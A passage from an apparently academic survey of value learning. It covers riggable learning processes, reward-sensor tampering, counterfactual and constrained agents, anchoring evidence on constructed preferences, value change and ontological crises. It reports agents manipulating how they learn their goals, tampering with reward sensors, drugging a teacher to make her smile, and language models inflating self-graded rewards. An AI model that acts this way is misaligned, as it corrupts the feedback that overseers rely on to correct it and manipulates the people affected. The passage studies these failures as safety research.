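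| Either answer, but they agree | Asks its father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first setup, the standard agent knows what its mother will say, but it can adopt the banker's function only by hearing her say it, so it takes five steps to reach money that was one step away. Going straight to the money would have been better under both functions, so this is another certain loss.

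In the second setup, the agent knows that both parents would say "doctor", so it asks neither. It still gives the banker's function a probability of 1/2, so it values the money at 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9. Under the doctor's function, the money has no value, and the agent only loses 0.1 for the step.

In the third setup, the standard agent asks its father because he is nearer. It expects 5.2, the average of 9.7 for the money and 0.7 for the stethoscope. It gets that average when its parents agree, but half the time they disagree, and then it fetches the wrong thing and gets −0.3, so its overall average is 2.45. This result depends on counting the mother as right. If the father's answer had defined the true function, the agent would have done nothing wrong. The first two results are stronger evidence, because in them the agent either loses on both functions or avoids a question on which its parents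 agree.

One could work out the best policies in such a small world by hand, but the experiments show that an ordinary learning algorithm finds them without anyone programming it to manipulate its own learning. A similar effect has since appeared in language models. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) found that when a model's grade for its own work determined its reward, the reward rose almost to the maximum while accuracy stayed low.

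### The counterfactual remedy

Armstrong and colleagues explain the counterfactual agent using the example of an envelope. If you tell an agent to maximise the utility function that someone will write in an envelope in an hour, it can write one itself. If you tell it to maximise the function that someone would have written if you had never switched the agent on, it can still write in the envelope, but it learns nothing by doing so about what that person would have written.

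The same idea can make any learning process uninfluenceable. Choose a default policy π and define a value specification by

P(*U* | η_π, μ) = Σ P(*h* | π, μ) × P(*U* | *h*), summed over complete histories.

The true function in each environment is then the one the original process would have reached if the agent had followed the default policy. The agent doesn't have to follow that policy. In the first two gridworld setups, it already knows what its mother would say, so it never visits her.

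Someone has to choose the default policy, and this choice can determine which utility function is true. If the default had been "go to the father", the third setup would have had a different correct answer whenever the parents disagreed. The default must also be harmless, or the agent will adopt the values of someone it would have manipulated.

The agent then has to predict what would have happened under a policy it isn't following. According to *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), it can learn to do this if people's feedback comes from stable causal mechanisms that would work the same way under the default policy. By contrast, inferring the true function directly by Bayes' rule requires a likelihood model that the agent can't learn from data, because it never observes the true function.

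The remedy can also make an agent ignore good advice. If the agent brings its mother news she wouldn't otherwise have heard, and she changes her mind, the agent ignores her new answer. An uninfluenceable agent may also still want information badly enough to get it in harmful ways, such as by interrogating someone.

Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge another drawback: if people can modify a learning process while it runs, it will almost certainly be riggable. An uninfluenceable process therefore has to be right from the start, including its definitions of "parent" and "asking", which conflicts with the hope of correcting the agent later. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions* suggests a compromise in which the agent plans as if its learning procedure will never change. The agent then has no reason to prevent a change, so its users can replace the procedure if it causes problems.

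### Compensation and constraints

Armstrong's 2015 paper proposes compensating the agent for changes in its values. When the agent switches from utility function *u* to *v*, it subtracts the utility it expects under *v* and adds what it would have expected if it had kept *u*. If these are 9 and 5, its new utility is *v* − 9 + 5, which has an expected value of 5, the same as before the switch. The agent therefore gains nothing by causing or preventing the change. But it also has no reason to seek out better values, and it would sacrifice anything it will value later for a tiny gain in what it values now.

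Everitt and Hutter instead restrict the agent's actions. In their model, rewards are evidence about the true utility function. Suppose a chess agent assigns a probability of 2/3 to a utility function on which losing is worth −1 and 1/3 to one on which losing is worth 1. A neutral position is worth 0 on both. Without the restriction, the agent loses on purpose and sets its reward sensor to read 1. That reading makes it certain of the second function, so it gives this plan a value of 1.

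The restricted agent makes two predictions of the reward in each state it might reach, one from its model of the world and one from its beliefs about utility. It may take an action only if the two predictions match. After the tampering, its world model predicts a reward of 1 with certainty, but its beliefs about utility give that reward a probability of only 1/3, so the agent may not carry out the plan. Everitt and Hutter prove that such an agent values states using the probabilities it currently assigns to the utility functions. To this agent, losing is worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so it prefers the neutral position.

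In a simulation with 20 states and ten candidate functions, an agent that maximised reward always tampered with its sensor. Under most settings, the restricted agent could choose only states without tampering.

The proof covers a single action followed by a single reward, and it requires the two predictions to match whenever the sensor is working properly. Everitt and Hutter ask whether Solomonoff-style priors on environments and on utility functions could meet this requirement, perhaps approximately, and leave the question open. If someone chose the two priors separately, I see no reason to expect their predictions to match while the agent has little data.

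### What uninfluenceable learning still permits

A commenter on *Learning and manipulating learning* objects that an agent whose learning is uninfluenceable may still manipulate people. Suppose the agent is certain from the start that its utility function counts its teacher's smiles. It has nothing left to learn about its utility function, so it can't rig that learning, but it has a strong reason to give her a drug that makes her smile. The objection is correct. The condition stops an agent from influencing which utility function it learns, but doesn't protect people if that function is bad.

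Rigging can also be hard to distinguish from an ordinary goal. The AI researcher Rohin Shah argued that an agent can't rig its learning if it acts optimally on a fixed prior over utility functions. The post *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins* responds that "start at 50–50 and update on what the programmer says" looks like a prior with an update rule, but the agent can rig it if it can influence what the programmer says.

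The post also describes an AI system that knows an operation would help a patient but can't operate without her consent. Its utility function ranks operating above not operating if she agrees, and the reverse if she refuses, so it tries to persuade her. An agent rigging a process for learning whether she wants the operation would do the same. Persuading her may corrupt the evidence if her answer is supposed to show what she already wants, but there may be nothing wrong with honest persuasion if her consent is part of what makes the operation acceptable.

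## Is there a fixed utility function to converge on?

An agent can corrupt the evidence of a person's preferences only if the person already has preferences. Most theories of value learning assume that a person has a single utility function and that it doesn't change while the agent learns it. Economists and psychologists have argued for decades about whether people have such a function.

### Discovered or constructed preferences

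The economist Charles Plott defended the optimistic view, which he called the discovered preference hypothesis, in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996). Sugden's summary in *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self* (2024) is that each person has coherent preferences that her decisions don't always reveal. Biases can sway her in an unfamiliar task, but with enough practice and enough at stake, her choices come to reflect the stable preferences she had all along. Houlding's shopper, who learns her tastes by eating bananas, fits this description well.

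In *The Construction of Preference*, Slovic reviews the evidence for the rival view that people often construct a preference when asked for it. Much of that evidence comes from preference reversals, in which people express different preferences when asked in two ways that should be equivalent. For instance, many people choose a likely small prize over a long shot at a large one, yet put a higher price on the long shot.

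The dispute affects the choice of likelihood model. If Plott is right, the learner can treat biases as noise and trust experienced choosers more than novices. If people instead form their preferences only when asked about them, there may be no earlier utility function for the model to refer to.

Sugden and three colleagues tested Plott's hypothesis around 2000 by having people repeat decisions for real money, sometimes in a market. Violations of expected utility theory often persisted. A defender could always reply that people needed more practice, which makes it hard to say what evidence would count against the hypothesis.

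### Anchoring experiments

The best-known evidence that preferences are constructed comes from *Coherent Arbitrariness*, a 2003 paper on anchoring by Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec. They showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard, with an average retail price of about $70. The students first said whether they would buy each product at a price in dollars equal to the last two digits of their social security numbers. They then stated the most they would pay for each, under rules that made an honest answer their best strategy.

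Students whose numbers were in the top fifth offered $56 on average for the keyboard, and those in the bottom fifth offered $16. Yet over 95% of the students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball, so their ranking of the two products was not arbitrary, even though their prices were.

The students may not have known how much they would enjoy the products. Ariely and colleagues therefore played people a sample of an unpleasant high-pitched noise, then asked them to name a price for listening to it again. Before naming a price, most of them answered a hypothetical question about whether they would listen again for a certain sum, which served as the anchor.

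| Setting | Average price after a low anchor | Average price after a high anchor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 132 people; noises of 10 to 60 seconds; anchors of 10¢ and 50¢ | 40¢ | 60¢ |
| 90 people; noises of 100 to 600 seconds; anchors from social security numbers | $3.55 | $5.76 |
| 53 people bidding at auction; a 30-second noise; anchors of 10¢ and $1 | 38¢ | $1.32 |

Everyone sensibly asked for more money to hear longer noises. But the gap between the groups in the first row did not close over nine rounds or in the auction. Bidders in the same auction moved towards each other's prices, and so towards whatever price the anchor had prompted.

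In another experiment, 44 students heard three different noises, each paired with a different anchor. Some saw 10¢, then 50¢, then 90¢, and others saw the same sums in reverse. By the third noise everyone had seen all three anchors, so a Bayesian who treated them as information would have had the same information in either order. But the later anchors didn't undo the effect of the first. Students who started at 10¢ asked for 45¢ on average, and those who started at 90¢ asked for 63¢.

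A learner that watched one of these students would probably seem to be making good progress. Her answers are orderly and consistent with each other, so its estimate of the price she puts on noise would settle. But it would have settled on a different price if she had started with another number. If the learner asks the questions itself, it also supplies the anchors, so its learning is no longer uninfluenceable.

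However, at the end of the social security experiment the students ranked the noise among ten other annoyances, such as narrowly missing a bus or finding that the milk was off. The anchor had no detectable effect on this ranking, but it did change the exchange rate between noise and money. That is still a serious gap, since a utility function has to contain such exchange rates, but it's a smaller one than having no preferences at all. In *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec argue that people sometimes don't know whether an experience is good or bad even after sampling it.

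### Do the results hold up?

Later attempts to replicate anchoring effects have had mixed results. Collins, in *Replicating anchoring effects*, quotes Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis, who found very weak effects on the prices of common goods and none on the prices of lotteries. Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014), in *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer*, presented new data and argued for caution about first findings, because the risk of a false positive depends on the experiment's power and on how many people are studying the question. Before that paper appeared in print, Uri, Joe and Leif (2013) responded in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review* that its results were entirely consistent with the original ones, and that Maniadis, Tufano and List had misdiagnosed a failure to replicate.

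*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 effect sizes from all kinds of judgements, finds a large average effect of about 0.8 standard deviations. The effect stays large after correcting for publication bias. But the evidence points to smaller effects, or none, when the anchor is a random number or people have incentives to answer well. The 2003 experiments on products and noises had such incentives, and some used more or less random anchors.

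*Anchoring on valuations and perceived informativeness* (2023) tested whether people are influenced only by numbers they take as a hint about the price. Some participants were told more than others about where the anchor came from. If so, a fuller explanation should have weakened the effect, but it made the effect stronger. It would therefore be rash to base a theory of human values on the $56 keyboard, or to assume that anchoring goes away once people understand what is happening.

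Constructed preferences may also be short-lived. Simon (2008) studied how people's preferences shift while they are making a decision. In one experiment the shifts had disappeared a week later, and in another they had disappeared within 15 minutes. Simon interprets this to mean that people construct preferences for the decision at hand, without binding themselves in later ones. This is hard to reconcile with a lasting imprint from the first decision, although the two sets of experiments measured different things. If the shifts fade to a stable baseline, a learner could try to estimate that baseline and ignore what people say while deciding.

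### Kahneman's true self

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman took a position between these views in an email exchange that Sugden published. He accepted that choices depend on context, but thought people often have a sense of which context brings out their "true self".

Someone who arrives at a theatre and finds that she has lost her ticket may refuse to buy another, even though she would have bought one if she had lost the same amount in cash. Kahneman and Amos Tversky informally asked people about both cases, one after the other. Those who began with the lost ticket often switched to buying after thinking about the lost cash, while those who began with the cash kept their answer. Kahneman inferred that people regard the answer about cash as more truly theirs.

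Other conflicts leave people dumbfounded. When a disease threatens 600 people, many prefer saving 200 for certain to a one-third chance of saving everyone. When the same options are described by how many will die, many prefer the gamble. People who see that they have contradicted themselves have no strong feeling, according to Kahneman, that either answer is the real one, so they have no true preference to discover on that question.

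A value specification could include the rule "Maximise the function that fits her choices in the context she thinks represents her best". This would work for the theatre tickets but give no answer for the 600 lives. Sugden doubts that it would work even for the easier cases, because people's views about which self is the true one may also depend on context. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* objects more broadly to economists' attempts to subtract people's mistakes from their choices. These economists picture a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell, which the paper finds problematic as both psychology and philosophy. The complaint seems right about the general picture, but it doesn't show that every correction is baseless, since the woman at the theatre does change her answer and doesn't change it back.

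### When values change

Even someone with definite values today may have different ones in ten years. If those values change by a computable law, a learner with a universal prior can learn it. Suppose a student's tastes switch once from the doctor's utility function to the banker's, on some day in the next 45 years. Specifying the day, out of about 16,000, takes about 14 bits. If each day after the switch provides 0.28 bits of evidence, as in the earlier example of a new job, the learner needs about 50 days to detect the switch. If the changes follow a regular law, a learner that has found the law can also predict future changes.

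But the law doesn't determine which of her utility functions should guide a choice that affects them all. Pettigrew's Aneri faces this problem in choosing between a career in conservation and one in the police. Suppose that, on a common scale, she now values conservation at 8 and the police at 4. A career in conservation wouldn't change her values, but after some years in the police she would value a police career at 9.

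If only her present values count, she should choose conservation, by 8 to 4. If she judges each career by the values she would have while living it, she should join the police, by 9 to 8. Pettigrew proposes that she maximise a weighted average of the utility functions of her past, present and future selves. Leaving her past selves out and giving her future self a weight of *w*, the police are worth

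4(1 − *w*) + 9*w* = 4 + 5*w*,

and conservation is worth 8 whatever *w* is. She should join the police only if *w* is more than 0.8.

The main objection to this is that the result depends mostly on the weights, which nothing about her values determines. If she sets them by her present standards, her present self still decides the matter. If rationality requires her to give her future self a fixed share, she may have to help a person she despises. Pettigrew leaves some of this to the agent, which is reasonable for a theory of rational choice but doesn't help a designer who has to specify a number. A weight of 1 on the future self is also dangerous because, as with Dewey's rule when learning is riggable, the best plan may be to become someone who is easy to please.

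What L. A. Paul calls transformative experiences make the problem harder. Paul distinguishes experiences that teach you what something is like from those that also change what you care about. Having a child may do both. Even if a woman knew exactly how parenthood would feel, she would have to choose between her current standards and the ones it would give her. Paul suggests that she ask instead whether she wants to discover who she would become.

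Some people do decide to have children this way. But nearly any drastic experience would be a discovery, including losing a leg, so she has to weigh the value of finding out against the value of what she might find. To do that, she needs the utilities that Paul said she didn't have.

In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2015) faces the same problem for a whole society. Hibbard thinks people can't adequately describe their values by any set of rules, and that an artificial agent should learn them statistically. But Hibbard also worries that AI systems may come to violate their design intentions as they and humanity evolve. Because humanity will keep evolving, there is good reason to doubt that a learned model of human values would ever converge. The model could be accurate in every decade and still never settle, especially if the system's own actions helped change those values.

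To stop an agent from corrupting the source of its rewards, Hibbard proposes a utility function that judges outcomes at one time by the values people hold at another. For example, it might judge the world in 2050 by the values people had before the agent was switched on. The agent would then have no reason to change people in 2050 to make them easier to satisfy. But the function would also ignore whatever people had learned by then. If a society had built such an agent in 1750, it would now have machines working to preserve the values of 1750.

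### When the world-model changes

An agent's utility function may also stop working when the agent learns something about the world. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes an agent that has been taught classical physics and whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects. Its utility function takes a list of moving atoms as input, but the new theory may not contain such a list.

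A utility function on histories of actions and observations avoids the crisis, since the agent can replace its theory of the world without replacing its senses. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because designers care about what the agent does to the world, and its observations are only a proxy for that. A value specification η doesn't avoid the crisis, since it has to cover environments whose programs use different concepts.

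De Blanc proposes writing the utility function for one model and translating it for another. A map φ takes each state of the new model to a state of the old one, or to probabilities for several old states. The utility of a new state is the average utility of the old states it maps to, weighted by their probabilities.

De Blanc looks for φ together with a map in the other direction. If the agent translates a state from the new model into the old one, predicts the result of an action there, and translates that result back, the answer should be close to what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold starting from the old model, and the two models' predictions of what the agent will see should also match. De Blanc measures each mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average extra log loss from using one set of probabilities when another is correct, and picks the pair of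 maps with the smallest total.

In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can step left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or in between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. A simple search from random starting points found several candidate maps, and the best of ten runs gave the matches below. The last column adds a different goal, in which the four old squares were worth 1, 2, 3 and 4.

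| New square | Old counterpart | Utility if the goal is the right end | Utility if further right is better |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 4 |

The agent should still walk to the right end, as most people would expect. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It covers only models that have finitely many states and share the same actions and sensors, and it becomes intractable for large models.

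A deeper limitation is that the method matches states by what the agent can do and see, which may not be what made them valuable. Suppose a hospital assistant values patients being awake, and its old model divides patients into those who respond and those who don't. A better model adds people who are conscious but paralysed. To the assistant they look and behave almost exactly like the unresponsive patients, so de Blanc's criterion would tend to match them with those patients and give their experiences no value. Most of us would say that the assistant had cared about consciousness all along, or should have, but nothing in the old model supports that. Someone seems to have to decide how to extend the old value in a case like this, and two reasonable people could extend it differently.

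### Values that no single function represents

Some people's preferences may be incomplete, meaning that for some pairs of options they neither prefer one nor find the two equally good. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, point out that the usual way of training language models on human preferences doesn't allow for this, because an annotator who sees two answers has to pick one. If she can't compare them, she may pick at random and choose differently the next time. Benavoli and colleagues prove that she will then appear to the learner to have limited rationality.

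Varying the options reveals the mistake. Suppose the student can't compare medicine with banking, and when forced to choose she picks each half the time. A learner that assumes random errors infers that the two are worth the same to her. Now add a small signing bonus to the banking job. She still picks each half the time, since a small bonus doesn't make the careers comparable, so the learner infers that banking with the bonus is also worth the same as medicine. But when she chooses between the banking job with the bonus and the same job without it, she takes the bonus every time, so no assignment of utilities to the three options fits all her choices.

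A set of utility functions does fit her preferences if she prefers one option to another only when every function in the set ranks it higher. The doctor's and the banker's functions form such a set. If the bonus adds 1 under both functions, both rank a career with the bonus above the same career without it, but they rank the two careers differently.

This looks just like being unsure which function is hers, but it calls for different behaviour. An uncertain student should spend a summer on the ward to find out, whereas a student whose values consist of both functions has nothing to find out. An adviser who averages her two functions and reports that medicine wins narrowly has invented a trade-off that she doesn't make. A universal prior can include programs that output sets of utility functions, so an agent could learn that she is like this, but it would need a rule other than expected utility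 to act on what it had learned.

Hibbard favours utility functions partly because, as he rightly notes, incomplete preferences don't identify a most preferred outcome. They still settle some choices. The student has no most preferred career, but she should never take the banking job without the bonus when she could have it with the bonus.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that a single utility function is the wrong model for any living thing. Organisms evolved many mechanisms for telling good from bad, at different times and for different situations, and the paper concludes that no one function could combine them. The complexity it emphasizes is not enough to establish this, because a utility function on complete histories can be as complicated as you like and can depend on every detail of the situation.

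The argument works better if the mechanisms conflict in a way that produces cycles. Suppose a person is moved by safety, curiosity and a wish for company. For safety, she ranks medicine first, then banking, then teaching. For curiosity, she ranks banking first, then teaching, then medicine. For company, she ranks teaching first, then medicine, then banking. If she compares careers in pairs and picks the one that ranks higher on two of the three motives, she picks medicine over banking, banking over teaching, and teaching over medicine. No utility function on careers can represent these choices. Whether real people's motives combine this way is an empirical question, and we can't answer it just by showing that people have many motives.

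### When every candidate is false

Bayes' rule still produces an answer if no utility function is right, or if the right one is not on the agent's list. Suppose the student considers two candidates, "lukewarm" and "enthusiastic". Both are false because neither correctly predicts how often a day on the ward will satisfy her.

| Utility function | Satisfying days on the ward | Value of medicine | Value of banking |
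| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The true one | 60% | 10 | 6 |
| Lukewarm | 50% | 4 | 6 |
| Enthusiastic | 80% | 12 | 6 |

A satisfying day multiplies the odds of lukewarm against enthusiastic by 0.5/0.8, and any other day multiplies them by 0.5/0.2. Since 60% of days are satisfying, the average evidence for lukewarm is

0.6 × log₂ 0.625 + 0.4 × log₂ 2.5 ≈ 0.12 bits a day.

This equals the divergence of the true probabilities from the enthusiastic ones, about 0.15 bits, minus their divergence from the lukewarm ones, about 0.03 bits. If the days are independent, then by the law of large numbers the total grows in proportion to this difference, so the student becomes certain of the candidate with the smaller divergence. If the divergences were equal, she could swing between the two forever, as in the earlier case of the job that satisfied her on half her days.

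Here, learning makes her choose worse. At even odds, medicine is worth (4 + 12)/2 = 8 to her and banking 6, so she would correctly choose medicine. Once the probability of lukewarm passes 75%, which takes about 13 days on average, she prefers banking. After 100 days, 60 of them satisfying, the odds are about 4,700 to 1 in favor of lukewarm, and she is sure she should choose banking, the wrong career. Lukewarm becomes more probable because it predicts her daily satisfaction nearly correctly, even though it badly underestimates how much the work matters to her. Perhaps much of that value lies in what happens to her patients after they go home, which her daily satisfaction hardly reflects.

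Good's theorem about free evidence still holds by her own probabilities, and before the summer she expected the evidence to help. But those probabilities gave no weight to the true utility function, so the theorem doesn't guarantee anything about how well she would do by that function.

A universal prior on environments would correct the prediction if it is a computable fact that 60% of her days are satisfying, because the prior would then include a program that predicts this. But the prior would not supply the missing utility function. If whoever wrote the value specification never allowed for someone who cares about her patients' later lives, or for someone whose preferences are incomplete, the specification will assign her one of the functions they did consider.
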